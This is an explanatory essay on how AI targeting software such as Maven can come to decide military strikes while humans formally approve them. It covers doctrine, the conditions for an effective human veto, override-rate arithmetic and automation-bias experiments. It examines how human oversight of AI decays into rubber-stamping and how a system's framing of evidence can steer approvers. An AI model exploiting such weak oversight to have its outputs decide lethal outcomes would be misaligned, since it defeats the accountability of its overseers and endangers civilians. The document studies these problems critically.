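# De facto delegation to AI running ahead of formal military doctrine

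## How a strike is approved and where software enters

Armed forces use software to find, rank and propose targets, while their published rules leave the decision to attack to people. De facto delegation to AI occurs when a person still formally makes that decision but the machine's output determines it, because the person cannot or does not exercise a real veto. This can happen without any change to the written rules. The best-known cases are the Patriot air-defence missile's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza, and the US military's use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026.

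Judging any of them requires knowing roughly how officers approve a strike when everyone follows the procedure. The American procedure is a convenient example because so much of it is public.

### One target, from detection to damage assessment

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the main doctrine on targeting shared by all the US services, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

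Suppose analysts looking at satellite images notice a warehouse where trucks seem to be delivering missiles. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, has already issued guidance on priorities, how to identify a target and who may approve what. An analyst proposes developing the warehouse as a target and opens an electronic folder on it. Intelligence staff record in the folder what the building does, why the enemy needs it and which point a weapon should hit. Once the folder meets the command's quality standard, the warehouse joins a list of candidate targets.

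The warehouse may then go to the intelligence agencies for vetting, a check that the building is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, since checking every target would overload the agencies, but recommend it when the risk of a mistake is high or the target may have a civilian use. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer. Every candidate target must be validated, however. A board or similar body confirms that the warehouse meets the commander's criteria and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

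The air, land or naval headquarters that wants the warehouse hit now nominates it for attack in a particular period. Specialists match weapons to it, and trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property. Under the doctrine, the decision "will not be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the region, the case goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. Military lawyers advise throughout, but the commander decides. British practice adds a policy adviser. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the legal adviser considers whether forces could strike lawfully, and the policy adviser considers whether they should.

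The joint force commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, and orders go out to the units. The doctrine's model timetable has about three days between the commander's guidance and the start of the day's flying. The crew plans the mission and checks that the target still matches the description in the folder. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the warehouse and its surroundings and recommend whether to attack again.

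That is deliberate targeting, and it gives perhaps a dozen people a chance to object. Now suppose that a missile launcher drives out of the warehouse. The staff switch to dynamic targeting, which has its own steps:

- **Find:** a sensor picks up something that might be a target.
- **Fix:** operators point more sensors at it, establish what it is and locate it precisely.
- **Track:** they keep it in view.
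- **Target:** operations staff validate it against the commander's criteria, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
- **Engage:** the chosen unit receives the order and attacks.
- **Assess:** analysts make a first estimate of the result.

Formally, a strike on the launcher must meet the same standards as a strike on the warehouse. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the launcher when they attack, and that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Commanders can also pass authority down to whoever has the best view. So the military deliberately gave such strikes the least human review, for good military reasons, before anyone added modern AI to the system.

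### Where software does the work

Computers have long helped with targeting. In an appendix to the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed such tools as "decision support technology" and listed target databases, electronic folders and programs that calculate the best pairing of weapon and target. No single tool covered the whole process. The Joint Chiefs also warned of the "temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Their example was weather data that flows directly between machines, so the person using it doesn't know how good it is or whether a forecaster has looked at it.

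Maven, which the software company Palantir builds, joins many of these pieces together. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes what a user sees. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around a possible target. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the label. The user selects the detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. These include the direction of attack and the munitions, according to remarks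 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Software is now involved in detection, identification, nomination, the choice of weapon, the strike order and the assessment. CSIS quotes Stanley as saying that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said staff once spent 97 percent of their time just gathering data. But each transfer also put the target in front of another person who might notice a mistake, and a single interface removes some of those chances. CSIS says the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but supports this with figures on speed and staffing and none on errors. Its account of the Pentagon's demonstrations goes from yellow box to strike order without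 mentioning a lawyer or a validation board, though these may have been left out only because they would add little to a demonstration.

A decision-support system gathers data and makes proposals to people but, unlike a weapon system, does not apply force. Summers compares the two by what each leaves for the human to decide. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a choice that a person has already made. Automated air defences complete an engagement by themselves, but within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Decision-support software affects an earlier step, the choice of what to hit.

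The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". Specialists disagree about whether that exemption covers Maven. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the former Navy fire control officer Emelia Probasco considers Maven a weapon system and wants its users trained accordingly. She compares it with older automated weapons, whose operators spent weeks learning how the machines fail before using them. Other targeting specialists told Manson that Maven should not count as a weapon, though they conceded that people had used it unofficially for targeting.

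### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about autonomous weapons usually describe human control by the person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the weapon is running.

The Department of Defense uses other terms:

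- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** once activated, it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot.
- **Autonomous weapon system:** once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

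*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The human is "out of the loop" when nobody supervises an autonomous weapon. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar transmitters without help, which arguably fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

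A weapon's category determines who must approve it. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive bans no weapon outright, as Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told reporters when the 2023 version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

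The definitions leave much open to interpretation. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that scatters in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one.

The word "selected" is a bigger difficulty for the question of delegation. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. If software identifies the launcher and puts it at the top of a list, and an officer clicks to accept it, then formally an operator has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. Whether the officer selected it in any fuller sense depends on what happened before the click, and the definition has no test for that.

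A weapon's category depends on operating procedure as well as engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack. Just Security attributes this restraint to both the drone's design and the standard operating procedure. To the extent that the restraint depends on procedure, a change of procedure could remove it. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category without fresh approval, so making such a change without that approval would break a rule.

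CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) argues for widening the rule so that software which selects targets and directs force counts as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there. This would close a gap, but the proposed definition still covers only software that can act "without further intervention by a human operator". It would exclude a system built to wait for a click on every proposal, even if the operator gave the proposal little thought.

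### The layers of rules, and what lies beneath them

Several layers of written rules apply to the officer at the computer, who is also influenced by factors that nobody issues as rules.

| Layer | Who can change it | Pace of change | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, by treaty or long practice | Decades | Yes |
| Policy directive | Defense secretary or deputy | Years | Yes |
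| Doctrine publication | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Five to six years between editions | Often |
| Rules of engagement | President, defense secretary, commanders | As fast as an order | Seldom |
| Unit procedure | Commanders and their staffs | Days to months | Seldom |
| Training | Military schools and units | Months | In part |
| Software defaults | Vendor, programme office, some users | Days to weeks | No |
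| Habit | Nobody in particular | From one shift to the next | No |

The paces in the upper rows are based on dates, but those in the lower five are estimates because nobody publishes a record of them. Governments mandated talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 and were still discussing a draft text in 2025. A single government can reinterpret existing law faster. For example, the United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, although the treaty definition does not mention them. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued editions of their targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, in April 2007, 2013 and September 2018. Commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional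 circumstances.

Lower-level documents are harder to access. The services' joint manual for dynamic targeting, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot read the detailed instructions for the fast track, where human review is thinnest. More information is public about training. In March 2026 the Army announced that it would bring Maven into its training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

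Software defaults are settings the user did not choose, such as how confident the model must be before a yellow box appears, which option sits at the top of the list, and how many clicks an approval takes. They steer attention much as a procedure would, and an update can change them. The Pentagon is trying to make updates faster. Its chief information officer signed procedures for AI-assisted software development on August 31, 2026, and they took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). CSIS describes a Maven tool that lets people build and release new functions without writing code. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be tested again after changes to the system, and an autonomous weapon may need senior approval again if its algorithms change substantially, but neither requirement applies to software that only makes proposals.

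Habit is the hardest layer to observe because no order, manual or update records when it forms. An officer who has accepted two hundred good proposals may spend less time on the next one.

An outsider can therefore read mainly the layers that change slowest. They are also loosely worded. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe a headquarters that studies each target for an hour or one that glances at it. The upper layers sometimes change first, since a new directive could allow the use of weapons that procedure now holds back. But if practice changes first in the lower layers, it is unclear what an observer can learn from the upper ones, and how late.

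## What de facto delegation means and how to recognise it

The record of an approved strike looks the same whether the officer spent two seconds or an hour on the target. Recognising de facto delegation therefore requires asking what the officer could and would have done if the machine had been wrong.

The delegation is real if the officer has no effective veto or doesn't use one. An effective veto is the ability to reject the machine's output for good reason. The reason matters because an officer who rejected proposals by rolling a die would be no more likely to stop a bad strike than a good one.

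Such a veto needs time, independent information, competence, authority and freedom from penalty. Other work on human oversight contains similar lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, names information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) includes incentives and "cognitive engagement". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the job. The five conditions leave out intentions. A reviewer can have everything she needs to veto and still not bother, so only her conduct shows whether she uses the veto.

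### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose software has nominated the warehouse from the earlier example, where trucks seem to be delivering missiles, as a target. The software is wrong, because the trucks are bringing flour. A captain must approve or reject the nomination. In each version below, she lacks only one of the five conditions.

Suppose she has drone footage that shows the sacks and knows how to read it, but lacks time because forty other nominations are waiting. She gives this one twenty seconds, which is enough to check the address against the no-strike list. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume rises.

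She could instead have the whole afternoon but no independent information. Her screen would show the software's label, its confidence score and a summary that a language model wrote from those two. She could read everything twice and find no mention of flour. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that in research teams, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

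An operator may lack the competence to judge a target even with the footage in front of her. She may be unable to interpret infrared images, or she may read them well but not look closely at stacked pallets because she doesn't know that this model tends to mistake them for missile canisters. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, hold that operators must understand how a system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They don't need to understand the model's internal workings, which even the developers can't trace in a large neural network. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare a good operator to an animal handler who has learned to read the animal's cues. Operators need time to learn a system this well, and some of what they learn may become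 obsolete if the developer retrains the model every few weeks.

She may also recognise the flour but have no authority to act on it. Her procedure lets her approve the nomination or return it for reprocessing, and when she returns it, the same nomination comes back an hour later. Only a colonel on another shift can remove it. In a milder version, she has the authority but nobody has told her, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists "role clarity" among its principles of oversight.

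In the last version, the captain may reject any target, but she must explain each rejection in writing, while an approval takes one click. Her unit reports its number of approved targets every evening, and the last captain who rejected many was reassigned to run a fuel depot, so she approves the target. A reviewer who can reject targets without penalty is still accountable, since carelessly rejecting good ones may get people on her own side killed. The no-penalty condition fails when a reasonable rejection leaves the reviewer worse off than an equally reasonable approval would.

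All five come in degrees, and a veto that works against one mistake can be useless against another. Twenty seconds would be plenty of time for the captain to notice a large red cross on the warehouse roof, for example. Judging whether she had a veto therefore also requires saying which error she was supposed to catch.

### The counterfactual test

Outsiders can seldom inspect a reviewer's working conditions, but they can sometimes look at outcomes. They can ask whether the outcome would have differed if the machine had proposed something else, and whether it would have differed if the human had been absent. If only the machine's proposal made a difference, the machine made the decision. If both made a difference, the person and the machine shared the decision. If neither did, somebody probably decided earlier, for instance by ordering the strike before the software ran.

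The second question gives the wrong answer if taken literally. Most decision-support software can do nothing until someone clicks, so there would be no strike without the captain. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The weapon would stop firing without him, yet he doesn't control it in any useful sense. It is better to compare him with a switch that closes whenever the bulb lights. If the switch would produce the same shots, he added nothing. The captain should likewise be compared with a script that approves every nomination.

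A single strike won't settle this comparison, because a careful captain and the script both approve when the machine is right. They differ only on bad proposals, so a test needs either a long run of cases or some bad proposals inserted on purpose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial that came fairly close to the second method. The researchers covertly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the human participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. That suggests strong influence, but measuring it would require knowing how often people chose the same option without an agent's advice. The participants were also not officers choosing targets. Deference can fade, too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

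The test shows who or what is making a decision, but not whether they should be making it. A machine that is nearly always right ought to influence outcomes. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. A reader who rejects that argument can still use the test.

### What does not count

A commander can openly delegate a decision to a machine. Wood and Rebera imagine one who watches an enemy mobilise and expects more threats than she can think about. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and overload use up, and suggest that she might save hers by giving an autonomous system the full targeting cycle for a limited set of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. Because she has delegated deliberately, she can set limits and answer for the result. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026)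 goes further, arguing that direct human control cancels the speed advantage of autonomy, so people should command the mission and leave execution to lower levels. A force that openly adopted this approach would no longer claim that a person had chosen each target.

Weapons that defend a ship or base within preset limits are a similar case. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such systems in 2015. Nobody claims that their supervisors approve each shot, so the description matches the practice. The two no longer match if the rules rely on supervisors to catch bad shots that they have no real chance of catching. Bode and Watts think this is common. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and their remaining role became both minimal and impossibly complex. The Patriot shootdowns are a test of that claim.

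Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems and argues that a system can extend its user's will even with no human in its loop. By that distinction, a fire-and-forget missile extends the will of the person who aimed it, although nobody can veto it after launch, whereas a target nomination that nobody examines looks like offloading, even with a human formally in the loop.

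A commander may deliberately accept more error. Suppose he lowers the confidence score that a building needs before the software may nominate it, knowing that more flour warehouses will be listed by mistake. The deaths that follow result from his decision, which may be unlawful, and blaming the machine would excuse him from responsibility. If a software update changed the score without his knowledge, he did not make that decision. Deliberate policy and de facto delegation can also occur together. If a commander chooses the error rate and also tells his reviewers to accept whatever appears on the list, he has set the policy, but neither he nor the reviewers are choosing individual targets.

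### A fast expert and a slow reviewer

An officer who approves a machine's nomination has in effect delegated the decision if she would not have stopped at a bad one. If she has twenty years' experience, approving it in five seconds doesn't show that she delegated, because, as Wood and Rebera point out, a veteran can judge quickly, reliably and with little effort where a novice would struggle. A correct approval doesn't prove she used her judgment either, since someone who approves everything is right whenever the machine is. The way to find out is to show her a bad nomination, probably late in her shift as well as early, because the same expert may judge less well after ten hours.

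A second reviewer has all day and works conscientiously, but sees only the machine's own evidence. She can catch a nomination that contradicts itself, such as one that places the warehouse in the sea, but not a false claim that is consistent with everything else on the screen. More output from the same machine may not help her much. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. When an error doesn't show in the evidence she sees, the machine has determined the outcome, although she may sincerely believe that she decided.

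To catch a system's mistake, a human reviewer needs information that is independent of the system at the step that went wrong. It need not come from a separate sensor. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video sees that there is no weapon. The video was probably the system's input too, but the reviewer can still use it to check the classification, which was the mistake in this case. The video would not help if the mistake were that someone had loaded footage of the wrong street. Reviewers don't know in advance which step will go wrong, so they can't be sure that a given source will be independent where it needs to be.

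### The objection from staff work

A general's staff spends three weeks preparing an operations plan. He reads the summary, asks two questions and signs the plan. Nobody used AI, so he hasn't delegated anything to it. But he still does badly on the five conditions, because he had little time and nearly everything he knew about the plan came from the people who wrote it.

The most serious objection to the idea of de facto delegation is that it seems to describe ordinary command. If a captain who relies on software has given up the decision, then so has every general who relies on a staff. Horowitz and Scharre add the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, yet most people would still say the pilot is in control. Horowitz and Scharre also insist that a usable standard must fit the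 weapons that forces already use without controversy.

One reply is that the general can question his staff. He can ask an analyst "Who saw the missiles?" and notice if she hesitates. Horowitz and Scharre write that relying on others "does not mean blind trust". This reply was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because people can question software too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that lets users ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. But the answer is more output from the system they are trying to check. If the model is opaque, no one can reliably see how it got from input to output, so its explanation may be plausible and still not be the real reason. People rationalise too, but an analyst can also check by telephoning someone who drove past the warehouse that morning. An AI agent with the right access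 could do some of that checking, which would narrow the difference.

Staff also bear responsibility for their decisions, which a machine cannot do. An analyst who makes up a report of missiles knows she can lose her career. Horowitz and Scharre argue that when a commander relies on other people's decisions, those people are responsible for them. Wood and Rebera say that a machine replaces only the functional part of a human role, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in the draft UN text that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. This is a good reason to treat reliance on staff and reliance on machines differently when assigning blame. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer mistakes from staff, because responsibility prevents a bad strike only if the prospect of being held responsible makes someone more careful beforehand.

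The remaining reply is that ten analysts make different mistakes and may catch one another's, while one model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand targets. That is plausible, but people can share a mistake too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine gunners confirmed it. He authorised fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The sources agreed, but they were probably less independent than they seemed, since the snipers and gunners were all tired, under threat and expecting the enemy. Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting AI make the decision.

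None of the replies draws a sharp line between staff and machines, and the objection shows that dependence alone can't be the test. The definition still holds because it depends on a missing veto, and a general who could not refuse his staff's plan would have delegated the decision to his staff. This problem is old, and the boards, lawyers and separate staff sections in the targeting process are partly remedies for it. The general's own veto was always weak. Most of the useful vetoes belonged to people below him who knew the details and could object. If software replaces those people, the general's work looks the same as before, but many of the objections that protected him are gone. An investigator should therefore look for an effective veto anywhere in the chain, not only at the signature.

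### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Diplomats and campaigners have debated much the same problem under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced in 2013 by the NGO Article 36. Roff and Moyes derived it from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. For control, they wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the capacity to intervene in time, and accountability. Their list covers most of what a veto needs but has little about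 whether a junior officer may refuse, or what consequences she would face if she did.

The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed partly because it was vague. The European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* credits it with a "constructive ambiguity" that could bring opposing governments closer. By 2019 states had agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, says the consensus goes no further. Some people took the phrase to mean that a human must press a button for every shot. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, written by someone who helped develop the concept, rejects that reading and says the idea was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern.

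One of the stricter versions came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns on these weapons. In 2014 it demanded full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back. Under their own standard, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must also test the weapon, and the force must train its users properly.

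Rubber-stamping breaches all of these versions. The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is harder to apply. The Pentagon's directive requires only that commanders and operators be *able* to exercise judgment, and a system can allow this even if officers click without looking, though one could argue that no judgment can't be an appropriate level. Horowitz and Scharre list the measures the 2012 version used to secure human judgment: safeties, realistic testing, clear interfaces, procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training and doctrine. These measures concern how people build weapons and prepare to use them, and none requires anyone to check whether a particular officer considered a particular target. Rubber-stamping would therefore be hard to prove as a breach. When the software only makes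 proposals, the directive may not apply at all, because it exempts systems that are not weapons.

Here is roughly how the standards apply to the cases above. The entries are interpretations, since nobody has ruled on any of them.

| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | ICRAC | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer clicks without looking | Breach | Breach | Unclear |
| Expert judges soundly in five seconds | No breach | Probably a breach | No breach |
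| Reviewer sees only the machine's evidence | Depends on what is "sufficient" | Breach | Unclear |
| Person aims a fire-and-forget missile | No breach | Breach if no one can abort it | No breach |

The word "appropriate" is also weak because routine rubber-stamping could come to qualify if common practice sets the standard. Bode and Watts argue that decades of operating air defences have created an unspoken norm that a small role for the operator is acceptable, and that this norm undermines the attempt to write a stricter one into law. The phrase "human in the loop" can make weak oversight seem acceptable too. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that people use it to imply safety without examining what the human achieves.

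Negotiators at the UN talks in Geneva combined the rival phrases in a paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the December 2025 draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025). Australia called such wording a pragmatic compromise, according to a United Nations transcript. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch focused less on the choice of term than on its consequences, and objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack such control. It also wanted negotiators to restore a deleted passage that required the weapons' effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible.

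Even a stricter draft might not have covered the captain and her flour warehouse, because the draft concerns systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and her click is an intervention. The talks ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and hear back from their experts in 2028, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

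## How much a short review can catch

In an invented example, the captain from the flour warehouse joins 19 other reviewers in a targeting cell. Each of the 20 works ten hours a day, and software sends them 1,000 nominations a day. Their combined 200 hours allow 12 minutes for each nomination, which is long enough to watch the drone footage, check its date and perhaps telephone someone who knows the street.

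Some reviewers in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds per target. At that pace, one person can review 180 nominations an hour. The captain could finish the day's list in about five and a half hours without the other 19 members of the cell, and the full cell could review 36,000 nominations a day. A report of 20-second reviews is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many reviewers and nominations there were. If the reviewers had time to spare, they hurried for some other reason, such as their orders or their trust in the software.

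A large number of targets can leave reviewers little time for each one. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The AI system would generate 18,250 a year, so the same staff would have less than 1/180 of the time to review each one.

### What an override rate leaves out

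Having enough time doesn't mean that reviewers catch the mistakes. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of the good ones that they reject too. Then, for *N* nominations:

- override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f
- errors that pass = N·e·(1 − c)

Suppose 10 percent of the captain's 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the cell rejects 2 percent of the list, all of them correctly. It has caught 20 errors and passed 80. If it had rejected 20 nominations at random, it would have caught about two errors. If only 2 percent of the list had been wrong, the same 20 correct rejections would have caught every error.

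| Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 98 |

A commander who sees only the override rate cannot tell these cells apart. Reviewers need to reject bad nominations more often than good ones, with *c* well above *f*. For the random reviewers, the two are equal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

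A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. Suppose the cell grows suspicious and rejects 80 of the 100 wrong nominations along with 90 good ones. Its override rate rises to 17 percent and only 20 errors pass. But more than half of its rejections are now mistakes, and a commander who is short of targets may well tell it to stop rejecting so many.

To find the error rate, someone has to check the nominations independently of the reviewers. A second team could draw 100 of the 980 approved nominations at random and spend several hours on each. In the cell that missed 80 errors, the team would expect to find about eight. To estimate the catch rate, the force could plant known errors. If reviewers caught 10 out of 50, the estimate would be 20 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percent.

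### The West Point experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject output that deserves trust. In a cell that reviews nominations, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

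Each person decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first five real rounds, the picture showed enough to work out the answer from a guide. The last five were harder, and some pictures completely hid one of the three features. After the person answered, an adviser offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

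In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer at the algorithm's suggestion 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures are low partly because the advice was right in about half the rounds. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

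Even these rates understate how many errors would get past a reviewer. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then received the same wrong answer from the algorithm, does not count as biased because there was no switch. Cadets scored 77 percent in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, which is generous because practice had no time limit, about 23 percent would have started out wrong and another 8 percent would have switched to the wrong answer, so about three in ten of the algorithm's wrong identifications would have passed. For the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, the figure would have been about two in three.

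The results on aversion are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier AI rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But only about half of those rounds had correct advice. If the figures mean what they seem to, people rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten, and the cadets' final answers were far worse than the ones they gave when practicing without help. The count probably includes everyone who had identified the aircraft correctly before the advice arrived and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

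The difference in automation bias looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, yet in the statistical model only being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores did not. That could reflect military training, the kind of student West Point admits, or cadets' interest in doing well at tasks they expect to face in their careers. The gap between the surveys may matter too. People's habits with machine advice could have changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025, even though, as Kahn and colleagues fairly argue, recognising aircraft is a skill that doesn't go out of date.

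Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the label didn't predict whether the advice was right, which was random either way. A reviewer in a targeting cell has a similar problem if a system that did well in tests is then used in a city or season, or against an enemy, that the tests didn't cover.

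### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which ran the exercise with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it, and the results roughly matched. People with the least background in AI switched answers after its advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

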